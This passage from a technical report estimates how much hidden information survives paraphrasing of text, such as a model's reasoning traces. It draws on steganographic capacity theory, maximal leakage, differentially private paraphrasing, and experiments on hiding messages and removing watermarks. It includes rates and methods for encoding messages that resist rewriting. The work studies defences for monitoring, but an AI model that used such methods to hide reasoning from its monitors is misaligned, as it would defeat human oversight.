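- X is what the sender writes in its place, and Y is what the paraphraser makes of X. The receiver sees only Y.
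- U is a symbol of a codeword. The sender and receiver have agreed on a large set of codewords, with many for each message.
- p(x, u | s) is the sender's strategy, the probability of each choice of X and U given S. The average distortion between S and X may be at most D₁.
- p(y | x) is the paraphraser's strategy. The average distortion between X and Y may be at most D₂.

The term I(U; Y) is the information that the paraphrase gives about the codeword. The sender can't use all of it for the message, because the codeword also has to suit the cover text. That is why each message has many codewords, from which the sender picks one that fits. The choice uses up I(U; S) bits, and the formula subtracts them. (U may need any number of different values, so strictly speaking the capacity is the limit as that number grows.)

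Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, give the solution for the simplest cover text, a series of yes-or-no statements that are equally likely to be either. Distortion is the share of statements that someone changes. In bits per statement, the capacity comes to:

| Paraphraser may change | Sender may change one in ten | Sender writes freely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| One in ten | 0.14 | 0.53 |
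| One in four | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| One in two | 0 | 0 |

When the sender and the paraphraser can each change one symbol in ten, Huo and Xiang's formula gives 0.21 bits for a receiver who knows the cover text. The rate is a third lower for a receiver who doesn't. But Cohen and Lapidoth found that the capacity is the same with or without the original when the cover is made of random numbers that follow a bell curve, a common stand-in for sound and images.

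### When the sender writes the whole text

A reasoning trace usually has no cover text, because the model writes all of it. S then drops out of the formula. Moulin and Wang note that the best choice is U = X, which leaves

C = max min I(X; Y),

with the maximum over p(x) and the minimum over p(y | x).

The minimum is the rate-distortion function R(D₂), the least information that a paraphrase of the required quality can pass on. The capacity is therefore the largest R(D₂) among all the writing habits the sender could adopt. Wang and Moulin show that a sender who must match the statistics of ordinary text exactly has no habits to choose among, so the capacity is R(D₂) for ordinary text. Agarwal and colleagues derived the same rate by asking how much a sender can get past any rewriter that stays within the distortion limit.

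Harmsen and Pearlman (2008), in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, cover cases where a detector inspects the sender's texts before an attacker alters them. They call a rate securely achievable if the probabilities of decoding error and detection both go to zero. Capacity under this definition depends on both the detector and the noise.

The game assumes a paraphraser that uses its allowance perfectly, so the value of the game is the lowest leak a defender can hope for. If rewording doesn't count against the allowance and the place must stay the same, the best colleague limits the hotel clerk to 2 bits per tip, the entropy of meaning when all four places are equally likely. The lazy colleague's extra 0.45 bits come from his habits, and a better paraphraser could remove them without changing the content.

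### Why it matters who moves second

In the formula, the sender chooses first and the paraphraser responds. This order can make a difference. For example, suppose the guest's question again dictates the place, and the colleague is willing to replace only one of the four phrasings, always with the same substitute.

If the colleague announces his rule first, the clerk avoids the phrasing that he replaces and uses the other three, which carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If the clerk has to commit first, the best plan is to use all four equally often. The colleague then replaces one of them with another and 1.5 bits get through, so each side does slightly better by moving second.

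The order stops mattering if, for each tip, the colleague picks at random which phrasing to replace and what to replace it with. When the clerk uses all four phrasings equally often, the colleague still changes one sentence in four on average, but the accomplice no longer knows which sentences to distrust, and the capacity falls to 0.79 bits. Neither the clerk nor the colleague can gain by changing strategy alone, and game theorists call such a pair of strategies a saddle point.

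A saddle point exists here because the colleague has the same options whatever the clerk does. Cohen and Lapidoth point out that this fails when the limit applies to the texts the sender actually writes. Suppose the colleague may change one tip in ten. If the clerk uses a certain phrasing in only one tip in ten, the colleague can replace it every time and erase the signal, but if the clerk uses it in half the tips, replacing it every time would exceed the limit. The sender's choice determines the paraphraser's options, so we can't simply swap the order in which they choose.

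Moulin and O'Sullivan, who first analysed the game, got this wrong. Cohen's thesis, *Information Theoretic Analysis of Watermarking Systems*, explains the error in the capacity they originally published for bell-curve covers. They had found a pair of strategies that looked like a saddle point, but the attacker's strategy would exceed its distortion limit if the sender put more power into the signal, as the best sender does. The true capacity is therefore higher than the published figure, which Moulin and O'Sullivan later corrected.

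With language models, either the sender or the paraphraser may adapt to the other. If a developer trains a model while a fixed paraphraser rewrites its traces, training can adapt the model's writing to the way that paraphraser rewrites text. Researchers call such a model an adaptive sender, and the relevant figure is the full capacity of that particular paraphraser. If the developer instead studies a finished model and fits a paraphraser to it, the paraphraser is the one that adapts, as in the formula. Testing a new paraphraser on a sender that has never encountered it measures neither case.

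Cohen and Lapidoth proved their capacity results for a receiver who doesn't know how the attacker works, and showed that telling the receiver wouldn't raise the capacity. Hiding the paraphraser's method from the receiver therefore doesn't lower the limit on hidden information. The sender and receiver do need a secret key, however. Wang and Moulin note that without one, an attacker who knows the whole code can read the message and remove it with a few well-placed changes, which they call a "surgical attack".

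### Maximal leakage

Capacity measures how fast a sender can communicate reliably, but some senders don't need reliability. If the hidden message is a password, the receiver can test a guess, so a small chance of success may be enough.

*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) uses an example by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith to show that mutual information can be a very misleading measure of leakage. Two systems each hold a random 80-bit password. The first reveals the whole password if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise reveals almost nothing. The second always reveals the first 11 bits. The mutual information is about 10.2 bits for the first system and 11 bits for the second, so the first looks slightly safer. But the first reveals the whole password one time in eight, whereas an attacker facing the second has one chance in 2⁶⁹ of guessing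 the remaining bits.

Their alternative, maximal leakage, is the largest factor by which seeing the output can multiply the chance of guessing anything about the input. Expressed in bits, it is

ℓ = log₂ Σ_y max_x p(y | x).

Each possible paraphrase has a highest probability of being produced, taken over all the texts the sender could write. The leakage in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of these probabilities. If the paraphraser ignores the sender's text, the sum is 1 and the leakage is zero. A leakage of ℓ bits means that seeing the paraphrase makes a correct guess about the hidden message at most 2^ℓ times as likely. The formula depends only on the paraphraser's probabilities, so this limit holds for any code the sender uses.

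Applied to the clerk's choice of phrasing, capacity and maximal leakage disagree about which colleague is worse:

| The colleague | Capacity, bits per tip | Maximal leakage, bits per tip |
|---|---|---|
| leaves half the sentences alone | 0.45 | 1.32 |
| always picks a different phrasing | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| turns the four phrasings into two standard ones | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ignores the clerk's phrasing | 0 | 0 |

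The lazy colleague has a leakage of 1.32 bits because seeing the tip raises the accomplice's chance of guessing the clerk's phrasing from one in four to five in eight. Suppose the clerk wants to send a 20-bit password. Sending it reliably would take at least 44 tips. If the clerk instead uses ten tips, with two bits in each and no error correction, the whole password will arrive intact 0.9% of the time, whereas a blind guess would succeed about once in a million. The leakage over ten tips is 13.2 bits, which means that no code could improve the accomplice's chance by a factor of more than 2^13.2, and this simple code already achieves that.

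Issa and colleagues prove that the measure stays the same if the attacker gets several guesses, needs only an approximate answer, or decides what to guess after seeing the output. Later processing can't increase it, and it adds up over independent uses. It is never smaller than the mutual information, so an upper bound on leakage is also an upper bound on capacity. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) develops a related measure based on how many guesses the attacker needs.

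The results also bear on how to build a paraphraser. Issa and colleagues found that adding independent noise to each input does poorly by this measure, and that rounding many inputs to the same output does better. Cohen and Lapidoth found something similar for capacity in their bell-curve game, where an attacker who adds noise without looking at the text leaves the sender a higher rate than one who uses the text. For a paraphraser, rounding would mean giving every text with the same meaning the same standard wording. Random rewording can do equally well only if the original wording has no influence on the result.

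Maximal leakage is hard to measure. Issa and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to estimate it grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs, and grows further if some inputs are rare. Even a 20-word sentence has far too many possible paraphrases for this kind of estimate, so a defender would have to calculate the leakage from how the paraphraser works.

### Differentially private paraphrasing

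Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023), in *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*, propose a paraphraser for which such a calculation is possible. Their aim was to stop people from identifying the author of a text by its style, and they borrowed a standard from the privacy literature. A paraphraser satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for any two originals D and D′ and any set V of paraphrases,

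Pr[V | D] ≤ e^ε × Pr[V | D′].

No paraphrase can then be strong evidence for one original over another. The condition also limits maximal leakage to ε / ln 2 bits, since each term in the sum is at most e^ε times the probability of y under any fixed text.

Their method, DP-Prompt, asks a language model to paraphrase the document and restricts how strongly it may prefer one token to another. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which these models write.) At each step the model gives every token j a score uⱼ and picks one at random with probability

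pⱼ = exp(uⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(uₖ / T),

where the temperature T controls how random the choice is. DP-Prompt first clips the scores, so that all of them lie between b₁ and b₂.

The bound follows in two steps. Suppose the paraphrase so far is the same, but the original is D′ instead of D. The score of token j can differ by at most b₂ − b₁, so the numerator can change by at most a factor of exp((b₂ − b₁)/T). Every term in the denominator can change by at most the same factor, and so can their sum. In the worst case one rises while the other falls, which gives

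pⱼ(D) / pⱼ(D′) ≤ exp(2(b₂ − b₁)/T).

Over n tokens the factors multiply, so ε = 2n(b₂ − b₁)/T. Utpala and colleagues proved this theorem, which requires that the private documents were not in the model's training data.

If scores are clipped to a width of 10 and the temperature is 1, the bound is 20 nats per token, or about 29 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits anyway, so the bound is correct but useless to the defender.

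Calculating the maximal leakage directly gives a somewhat better figure. A token is most likely when it has the top score and all the others have the lowest, and its probability is then

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 127,999) = 0.147.

The sum over all tokens is at most 128,000 × 0.147, or about 18,800, so the leakage is at most 14.2 bits per token. That limit is below 17 but still high, even though clipping to a width of 10 already ruins the text. Where only one word will do, this paraphraser would pick it at most 15% of the time and otherwise produce a random token.

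For the theorem to guarantee leakage of at most 1 bit per token, 2(b₂ − b₁)/T has to equal ln 2. This can be done by clipping the scores to a width of 0.35 at temperature 1, or by keeping the width at 10 and raising the temperature to 29. In both cases, the model's most likely token would be at most 1.41 times as likely as its least likely one, so the output would be close to a random draw from the vocabulary. The direct calculation of leakage would allow a ratio of 2 instead of 1.41, but the text would be no more readable. Even at 1 bit per token, a 500-token paraphrase could leak up to 500 bits.

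Better clipping can't solve this, because the definition covers any two originals, including ones with different meanings. A paraphrase that reliably preserves which of four places the clerk recommends must leak 2 bits. To limit what the wording adds, a defender would need a guarantee that compares only originals with the same meaning. Metric differential privacy, a relaxed standard that Utpala and colleagues also describe, partly does this by allowing a larger ratio for originals that are further apart. The mechanisms they tested under that standard replace words one at a time, and the results can be hard to read. One turned the end of a restaurant review, "with that view who cares", into "with has view, that ashamed one".

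Utpala and colleagues also judged their method by experiment rather than by ε. They measured how well a classifier could identify which of ten candidates wrote a review, using F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.99 on original film reviews and 0.97 on original business reviews. After ChatGPT paraphrased the reviews, a classifier trained only on originals scored about 0.45 and 0.25, while one trained on paraphrases, an adaptive receiver, still scored about 0.89 and 0.74. A separate classifier that judged whether a review was positive or negative did as well on the paraphrases as on the originals.

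Picking the right author from ten equally common ones 90% of the time takes about 2.5 bits of information per review. Some of that information may come from content, since reviewers have favourite subjects as well as favourite phrases. But some wording also survived the paraphrasing. In the paper's sample, ChatGPT's fluent paraphrase of the restaurant review, at a temperature of 1.5, kept the reviewer's misspelling "portabello" and the quotation marks around "fries".

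## Experiments that hide messages in text and then rewrite it

Researchers in linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary language, have often measured how much hidden information a text can hold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 methods. There is less evidence on how much of a message survives rewriting, because most designers assume that the text will reach the receiver exactly as the sender wrote it.

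Researchers report rates per word, per token or per sentence. These convert roughly to bits per KB, taking a kilobyte of English as 170 words or about 225 tokens.

### Synonyms, sentence structure and translation variants

Before language models could write fluently, a sender usually hid a message by altering an existing text. The simplest way is to swap words for synonyms, but few words have a synonym that fits the context, so each word carries little hidden data on average. In *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2026), Xiang, Ou and colleagues rebuilt three recent methods in which a language model suggests the substitutes. They measured 0.11 to 0.25 bits per word, or about 18 to 43 bits per KB.

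An ideal paraphraser would remove all the information hidden in synonym choices, since synonyms differ only in wording, but a real one leaves some of it. Suppose each choice is between two words, and the paraphraser keeps the sender's word half the time and otherwise picks one of the two at random. The receiver then sees the wrong word one time in four, so each choice carries only 0.19 bits, and 43 bits per KB fall to about 8. If the paraphraser keeps only one word in ten and picks the rest at random, about 0.3 bits per KB remain. Even these figures are too high, because real paraphrases also add, drop and merge words, and the receiver can lose track of which word carried which bit.

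A sender can also vary the structure of a sentence, for instance by switching between active and passive or moving a clause. According to the survey by Yan and colleagues, such methods read naturally but hold little, because each choice takes up a whole sentence. In the English sentences that Xiang and colleagues used, one bit per sentence comes to about 0.04 bits per word, or 6 bits per KB. Translation variants work on the same scale. Here the sender chooses among several renderings of a sentence, such as those that come from translating it into another language and back. With 16 acceptable renderings, each sentence would carry 4 bits, or some 26 bits per KB, and doubling the number of renderings would add only one more bit per sentence. (These are calculations from the number of options, not measured rates.)

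Different wordings of the same sentence are paraphrases of one another, so an ideal paraphraser would treat them all alike. If a real paraphraser works sentence by sentence, a message hidden in the order or number of sentences is more likely to survive than one hidden in the grammar.

### Text written by a language model

If a language model writes the whole text, the message can influence the choice of every token. The less predictable the text is, the more information it can hide. *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (Perry, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that begins "At the museum I saw a Tyrannosaurus". The next word is almost certain to be "Rex", so it can carry almost no hidden information.

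Measured rates vary widely. Xiang and colleagues got 5.2 and 5.5 bits per word, or about 900 bits per KB, from two methods that let the model use its full vocabulary. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (Yan and Murawaki, 2025) reports experiments at 2 to 6 bits per token. *Anchored Sliding Window* (Yan, Meng and Murawaki, 2026) reports about 1 bit per token, or 225 bits per KB, with a model trained to follow instructions. The lowest figure comes from *Semantic Steganography* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), where standard methods hid only about 0.18 bits per token, or 40 bits per KB, when the model was given restrictive prompts. Some sentences could not hold a single bit. A model working on a well-defined problem is probably closer to this last case than to the first.

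High-rate messages of this kind can fail even if nobody changes the text. Yan and Murawaki found that 5 to 10% of 128-bit messages were decoded incorrectly because the receiver's software split the text into tokens differently than the sender's did. For example, the sender's model might write "no" and "body" as two tokens, and the receiver's software would read "nobody" as one. This typically affected fewer than one token in 200, but a single mismatch can corrupt everything after it.

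The damage spreads because the receiver has to reconstruct the predictions the sender's model made at each step, which depend on all earlier tokens. In *Anchored Sliding Window*, changing two random tokens left the predictions intact at only 35% of positions, and changing three left 25%. These figures are close to one third and one quarter, the average shares of a text that come before the first of two or three randomly placed changes. Everything after the first change was therefore lost, and a paraphraser usually changes something in the first sentence.

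The sender can limit the damage by making each choice depend only on recent text. In the same experiments, this kept the predictions intact at 96% of positions after two changes and 94% after three, and the rate stayed at around 1 bit per token or above. But it also made the texts easier to detect. A trained classifier distinguished ordinary high-rate texts from innocent ones with 56% accuracy, barely better than guessing, but its accuracy was at least 75% for texts made this way. The experiments tested changes to individual tokens, not paraphrasing, which can alter every part of the text.

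### Why high rates tend to be fragile

Better decoding can stop errors from spreading, but paraphrasing would still damage messages hidden at high rates. To hide 5 bits in every word, a sender has to use nearly every difference between one possible text and another, including many differences in wording that a paraphraser can change. Sending at full rate also leaves no capacity for the redundancy that the coding theorem requires for correcting errors.

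However, a failed decoding doesn't prove that the paraphrase removed all the hidden information. When a message determines every token, it also helps determine what the text is about, and a faithful paraphrase preserves the subject. The receiver's program can't use this remaining information because it works from the exact tokens.

### Weak and strong robustness

Perry and colleagues built methods for hiding messages that are meant to survive rewriting. They assume the paraphraser is a government censor who reads everyone's messages and wants to destroy hidden ones. The censor has to preserve the visible meaning, because people would protest if their ordinary messages arrived garbled.

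Robustness is defined through a game in which an adversary picks a message to hide and the conversation that comes before it. The sender's program uses a secret key to write a text that contains the message. The adversary then alters the text, and wins if the alteration stays within a set limit and the receiver decodes the wrong message. A method is robust if no efficient adversary has more than a negligible chance of winning.

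- Under *weak robustness*, the altered text must keep enough short stretches of the original. If the original x has |x| symbols, at least ε(|x| − k + 1) of its runs of k consecutive symbols must also appear in the altered version, where ε is a fraction close to 1 for mild tampering.
- Under *strong robustness*, the altered text x′ must stay close in meaning, so that distance(E(x), E(x′)) ≤ δ. Here E is an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning.

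Neither definition implies the other. Inserting "not" into a long sentence reverses its meaning but leaves most of the runs intact, while a thorough paraphrase breaks up most of the runs without changing the meaning. Strong robustness is the relevant standard for a defender who paraphrases, though Hoche and colleagues' tests of similarity measures showed that embedding distance measures meaning imperfectly.

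The proof for the strongly robust method assumes that any two texts within distance δ encode the same hidden bits. This is hard to satisfy because small rewordings that each preserve the meaning can add up to a change in meaning. A series of them can lead from a text that encodes 0 to one that encodes 1, and the bit has to flip at some step. Texts near that step are always at risk, so only experiments can show how often a message survives.

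### Three-bit messages

Perry and colleagues tested both their methods with 3-bit messages. The first, designed for weak robustness, is a type of multi-bit watermark, which spreads each bit thinly over the whole text. By their formula, a 3-bit message needs about 8,000 tokens, a rate of less than 0.1 bits per KB.

Even that length is optimistic, because the formula only keeps the receiver from mistaking a 0 for a 1. If all three bits are 1s, the receiver would miss each of them about half the time in a text of exactly that length. Making both kinds of error equally rare would take about four times as much text. The required length also grows slightly faster than the square of the number of bits, so a 30-bit message would need about 1.4 million tokens by the same formula. The coding theorem shows that a steady rate is possible for long messages, but this method falls far short of it.

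In a test on 12 texts, the method still worked well after an attack shuffled up to 20% of a text. It also withstood paraphrasing of up to about 5%, but message recovery fell quickly beyond that. Paraphrasing the whole text would probably destroy the message.

The second method, designed for strong robustness, reads its bits from the overall meaning of each passage. It needs about 100 times fewer tokens per bit. If that ratio holds for the 8,000-token example, the rate is around 8 bits per KB. A language model paraphrased up to half the passages in 20 texts, and the receiver recovered every message. With only 20 texts, though, a method that fails one time in ten would still have a 12% chance of recovering every message.

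Automatic synonym swaps did slightly more damage than the paraphrasing model, with 95% recovery when they were applied to half the passages. A message hidden in meaning can be more vulnerable to a clumsy rewriter than to a skilled one. The swapping software sometimes changed the meaning, for example by replacing "not" with "non", whereas the paraphrasing model mostly preserved it.

A separate test is more informative for a defender, because a model paraphrased every passage. Perry and colleagues checked how often a passage and its paraphrase stood for the same bit, using two ways of reading the bit:

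| Type of passage | Same bit after paraphrasing | Capacity, bits per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Long, from a continuing conversation | 77% and 84% | 0.22 and 0.36 |
| Replies to a fixed opening | 88% and 92% | 0.46 and 0.58 |
| Short | 93% and 95–97% | 0.63 and 0.71–0.81 |

The capacities are calculated by treating each passage as a binary symmetric channel. They are somewhat too high, because one of the two readings gave one value more often than the other, which produces some agreement by chance. At these capacities, 8 bits per KB before paraphrasing would become about 2 to 7 afterwards. Roger and Greenblatt's limit of 3 bits per KB lies within that range, though it comes from quite different schemes.

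The sender can also fail to finish within the budget, as happened in one of 20 attempts to hide 8 bits with the more accurate reading. Perry and colleagues attribute such failures to points in a conversation where nearly everything the model might say next stands for the same bit, as when the guest in the hotel example asks a question with only one right answer.

### Messages in what a text mentions

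*Semantic Steganography*, from December 2024, is earlier and reports a higher rate. Bai and colleagues hid messages in the choice of people, places and things that a text mentions. They reported 28.5 bits per sentence, compared with 2.6 for a standard method that hides bits token by token. Most of this difference comes from sentence length, which averaged about 72 tokens for the new method and 14 for the standard one. Per token, the rates are 0.40 and 0.18 bits, so the new method holds about twice as much. At English token lengths, 0.40 bits per token would be about 90 bits per KB, but this conversion is especially rough because the paper's samples of paraphrased text are in Chinese.

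Bai and colleagues then had GPT-4 paraphrase the texts, with instructions to keep the length and meaning about the same. The receiver decoded 42% of texts that mentioned one chosen item, 29% of those with two, 23% with three and 21% with four. With the standard method, it decoded none. In one sample, the paraphrase changed a film's "extras" to "temporary actors" but kept the chosen items, "actors" and "audience".

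If each item had survived independently 42% of the time, all four would have survived in only 3% of texts. All four actually survived in 21%, which suggests that some paraphrases preserved every item while others lost several. The receiver also did better with closer paraphrases, decoding more than 75% of those that scored above 0.9 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity. Many of the failures may therefore have come from paraphrases that changed the meaning slightly.

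A receiver who decodes only 21% of texts can still learn a lot, if the sender spreads a long message over many sentences with an error-correcting code. Suppose that each sentence carries 28.5 bits, and that the receiver reads it correctly 21% of the time and otherwise gets a random wrong answer. The capacity is then

0.21 × 28.5 − 0.74 ≈ 5 bits per sentence,

where 0.74 bits is the cost of not knowing which sentences are right. That is about 16 bits per KB, several times what Roger and Greenblatt found. However, the texts were modelled on everyday conversation, in which a sender can bring up almost anything. Bai and colleagues note that their method has no room at all if the prompt is "1+1=".

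### Rate against survival

The results so far, with all rates converted roughly to bits per KB, are:

| Where the message is | Rate before rewriting | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Every token, full vocabulary | 900 | One changed token can spoil the rest |
| Every token, restrictive prompt | 40 | No texts decoded after paraphrasing |
| People, places and things mentioned | 90 | 21–42% of texts decoded after paraphrasing |
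| Overall meaning of each passage | 8 | 77–97% of bits unchanged after paraphrasing |
| Faint preferences spread over all tokens | under 0.1 | Recovery drops once paraphrasing affects more than about 5% of the text |

In these experiments, how well a message survives paraphrasing depends more on where it is hidden than on how dense it is. The method with the lowest rate does badly because its bits are still in the wording. The method based on people, places and things holds more than twice as much as the token-by-token method does under a restrictive prompt, but it survives better because its bits are in the content.

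The trade-off between capacity and robustness is clearer among messages hidden in content. Hiding a message in the overall meaning of a passage instead of a list of specific items cuts the rate by a factor of about ten but makes each bit much safer from paraphrasing. Mentioning four items instead of one puts more bits into a text but halves the chance of decoding the message. Anwar and colleagues found that a more aggressive paraphraser disrupted more hidden messages but also damaged the content.

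### Shared keys and programs

In all these experiments, the sender and receiver had agreed on a method in advance. They shared a decoding program, usually a secret key as well, and often the same language model and prompt. Xiang and colleagues' own method is an extreme case. It leaves the text unchanged, so the text carries no hidden bits, and stores the message in a specially trained model that the receiver must also have.

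A model that reads its own reasoning may have neither a key nor a program for encoding and decoding. Encoding was also easier in these experiments because a program could discard failed drafts, and a model writing a reasoning trace has no outside program to do this. Perry and colleagues' sender needed two or three drafts per bit on average, and Bai and colleagues' sender had to rewrite about four texts in ten at least once.

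The measured rates are therefore not evidence that a model would hide this much in its own reasoning. But none of these senders had trained against the paraphraser that rewrote their texts, and a sender that had might preserve more hidden information.

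## Experiments that try to remove watermarks by paraphrasing

Paraphrasing is a standard attack on text watermarks, so researchers who propose a new watermark usually report how often a detector still finds it in paraphrased text. Their tests use newer and stronger paraphrasers than most of the steganography experiments do. The tests measure detection rather than message recovery, but a detection rate can be converted into bits, which gives a lower limit on how much information in the wording survives paraphrasing.

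### The green-list watermark

Most text watermarks descend from one that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model writes each token, a program hashes the preceding token with a secret key to get a number that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs. The program uses this number to split the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. It then adds a bonus δ to the score of every green token, and the model uses the adjusted scores to pick its next token.

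With δ = 2, each green token becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely relative to each red one. If green and red tokens would each have had half the probability, the model now picks green 88% of the time. But if a red token would have had 99% of the probability, as with "Rex" after "Tyrannosaurus", and green tokens the other 1%, the chance of a green one rises only to 7%. The watermark therefore sits mostly in places where several words were plausible, and a paraphraser can choose different words in those same places.

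The detector needs the key but not the model. It reconstructs the green list for each position, counts the green tokens G among the n tokens of the text, and computes

z = (G − γn) / √(γ(1 − γ)n).

Here γn is the expected number of green tokens in unmarked text, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token text has 140 green tokens instead of the expected 100. The standard deviation is √50 ≈ 7.1, so z = 40 / 7.1 ≈ 5.7. Text written without the key would score this high by chance about once in 100 million texts. If a 1% false alarm rate is acceptable, the threshold can be much lower, at z = 2.33, and a text this long would pass it with 117 green tokens.

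### Weak signals return with length

A token in the paraphrase counts as evidence only if both it and the token before it survived, because the preceding token determines the green list. The other tokens are green or red by chance, so they dilute the signal but don't cancel it.

Suppose the paraphrase leaves 30% of the excess. A 200-token text then has 112 green tokens instead of 140, and z falls to 1.7, below the threshold. But the excess grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length. In this example z = 0.12√n, so the average paraphrase reaches the threshold at about 380 tokens, and z returns to 5.7 by about 2,200 tokens.

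If a paraphraser leaves a fraction f of the excess, the detector needs 1/f² times as much text to reach the same z. If 10% of the excess remains, the detector needs 20,000 tokens instead of 200. A paraphraser that makes a watermark undetectable in a short passage may therefore do little to hide it in a long document.

In tests on text that had not been paraphrased, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMarkX*, found that their detector was more accurate on longer texts. It caught 86% of marked texts at 100 tokens and 97% at 500, while its false alarm rate fell from 1.4% to 0.4%. Te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, suggest pooling several texts from the same source when each is too short to judge alone.

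### Detection rates after paraphrasing

*Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense* (Krishna et al., 2023) describes an early test of paraphrasing as an attack. Its paraphraser, DIPPER, has separate settings for how many words to change and how much to reorder. Researchers still use DIPPER as a benchmark, and many now also use general-purpose language models.

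*DMark* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) adapted the green list to diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of a text in any order. The preceding token may therefore not exist yet when the program needs it, so DMark predicts missing neighbours and also uses the token that follows. It detected 92 to 99.5% of marked texts with 1% false alarms. After GPT-5-nano paraphrased the texts, with no instruction except to keep the meaning, DMark detected 51.2%. After DIPPER paraphrased them on a mild setting, it detected 72.6%. A plain green list on a diffusion model detected 17.0% after paraphrasing by GPT-5-nano, but it had detected only 50 to 71% before paraphrasing.

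Xue and colleagues built their watermark, OpenMark, into the model's weights, so the model produces it while writing normally, with no outside program adjusting its token scores. At a nominal 1% false alarm rate, their detector caught 92% of 200-token texts before paraphrasing, 32% after one rewrite by Qwen3.5-9B, and 17% after three rewrites in a row.

They also tried a paraphraser tuned to remove the watermark, with access to the detector. It produced eight versions of each text and kept the one with the lowest score, which cut the detection rate to 3%. If each version had an independent 32% chance of scoring above the threshold, all eight would do so in only about one text in 9,000. The actual rate is far higher, which suggests that some texts keep their watermark through almost any rewording.

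Te Lintelo and colleagues work with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. They trained a watermark into three experts and tested it on 300-token texts. Paraphrasing by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reduced detection from 95.3% to 34.9% for OLMoE and from 91.6% to 57.0% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Since the method and paraphraser were the same, the watermark's survival evidently also depends on the model that writes the text. The detector falsely flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased unmarked texts. This control is important for covert channels, where the receiver sees only paraphrased text.

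These rates give a rough estimate of how much of the signal is left, assuming that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for marked and unmarked texts. At a 1% false alarm rate, detecting 92% of marked texts requires their average score to be 3.7 standard deviations above that of unmarked texts, while detecting 32% requires 1.9. One rewrite therefore left about half of OpenMark's signal, and three left a little over a third. The same calculation gives about half for OLMoE and two thirds for DeepSeek. By this estimate, a single pass by a modern language model leaves more of the signal than the 30% assumed in the example above.

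Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *DenMark*, tested a watermark carried in meaning. An embedding model represents the meaning of each stretch of about 25 tokens as a vector, and the key specifies which directions to favour. While writing, the program tries several continuations and keeps the one whose vector points furthest in those directions. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote, shortened, expanded or paraphrased the 150- to 300-token texts. DenMark detected an average of 80% of the altered texts at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 44% for the best of four other watermarks. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased a whole text at once, DenMark's detection rate ranged from 73% to 89% across the nine combinations of model and prompts in the main results.

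This fits the theory, since a paraphraser has to preserve meaning. But the model has to slightly change what it would otherwise have said in each stretch of text, and searching for suitable continuations makes it write about 12 times slower.

### When a removed watermark counts as surviving

*Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) tested three published watermarks against a range of older tools, using 100 prompts. One of the watermarks uses the same green list throughout the text, so each surviving word counts toward detection even if the words around it change. Before the attacks, texts with this watermark had an average z-score of 8.43, and unmarked texts averaged −0.52. Machine translation into German, Spanish or French and back left the watermarked average above 6, while the Pegasus paraphraser reduced it to 0.93.

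Ng and colleagues count the watermark as removed only if z falls below zero, which happened to 23% of the Pegasus paraphrases. This makes the watermark look harder to remove than it is, because many unmarked texts also score above zero. If the scores are normally distributed with the reported averages and spreads, a threshold that flags 1% of the unmarked texts would flag only about 6% of these paraphrases.

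The choice of measure can even reverse a ranking. For SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, Pegasus had the highest removal rate of any attack, at 14%. But going by the average score, it left about 60% of the signal, while swapping in synonyms left about 15%. Pegasus had very uneven results, with some texts losing the watermark completely and others keeping nearly all of it. (The synonym swaps also multiplied the number of grammatical errors by about ten.)

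### From detection rates to bits

To turn detection into information, suppose the sender marks half of the texts at random and the receiver learns only whether the detector raises an alarm. Let t be the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The mutual information between the mark W and the alarm A is

I(W; A) = h((t + f)/2) − ½[h(t) + h(f)],

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p.

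After GPT-5-nano paraphrases DMark's watermarked text, the detector still flags 51.2% of it (t = 0.512), with a false-alarm rate of 1% (f = 0.01). If half of all texts are watermarked, the detector flags 26.1% of them, so the entropy of its output is h(0.261) = 0.83 bits. Given whether a text is watermarked, the average remaining entropy is half of 1.00 + 0.08, or 0.54 bits. The difference, 0.29 bits per passage, is the information the detector's output provides about whether the text is watermarked. At a detection rate of 3% and the same false-alarm rate, the formula gives 0.004 bits.

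| Watermark | Paraphraser | Tokens | Detected | False alarms | Bits per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenMark | GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 150–300 | 79% | 1% | 0.55 |
| DMark | DIPPER, mild setting | 200–256 | 72.6% | 1% | 0.49 |
| Three experts, DeepSeek | Qwen2.5-7B | 300 | 57.0% | 1.1% | 0.33 |
| DMark | GPT-5-nano | 200–256 | 51.2% | 1% | 0.29 |
| Three experts, OLMoE | Qwen2.5-7B | 300 | 34.9% | 1.0% | 0.17 |
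| OpenMark | Qwen3.5-9B, once | 200 | 32% | 1% | 0.15 |
| OpenMark | Qwen3.5-9B, three times | 200 | 17% | 1% | 0.07 |
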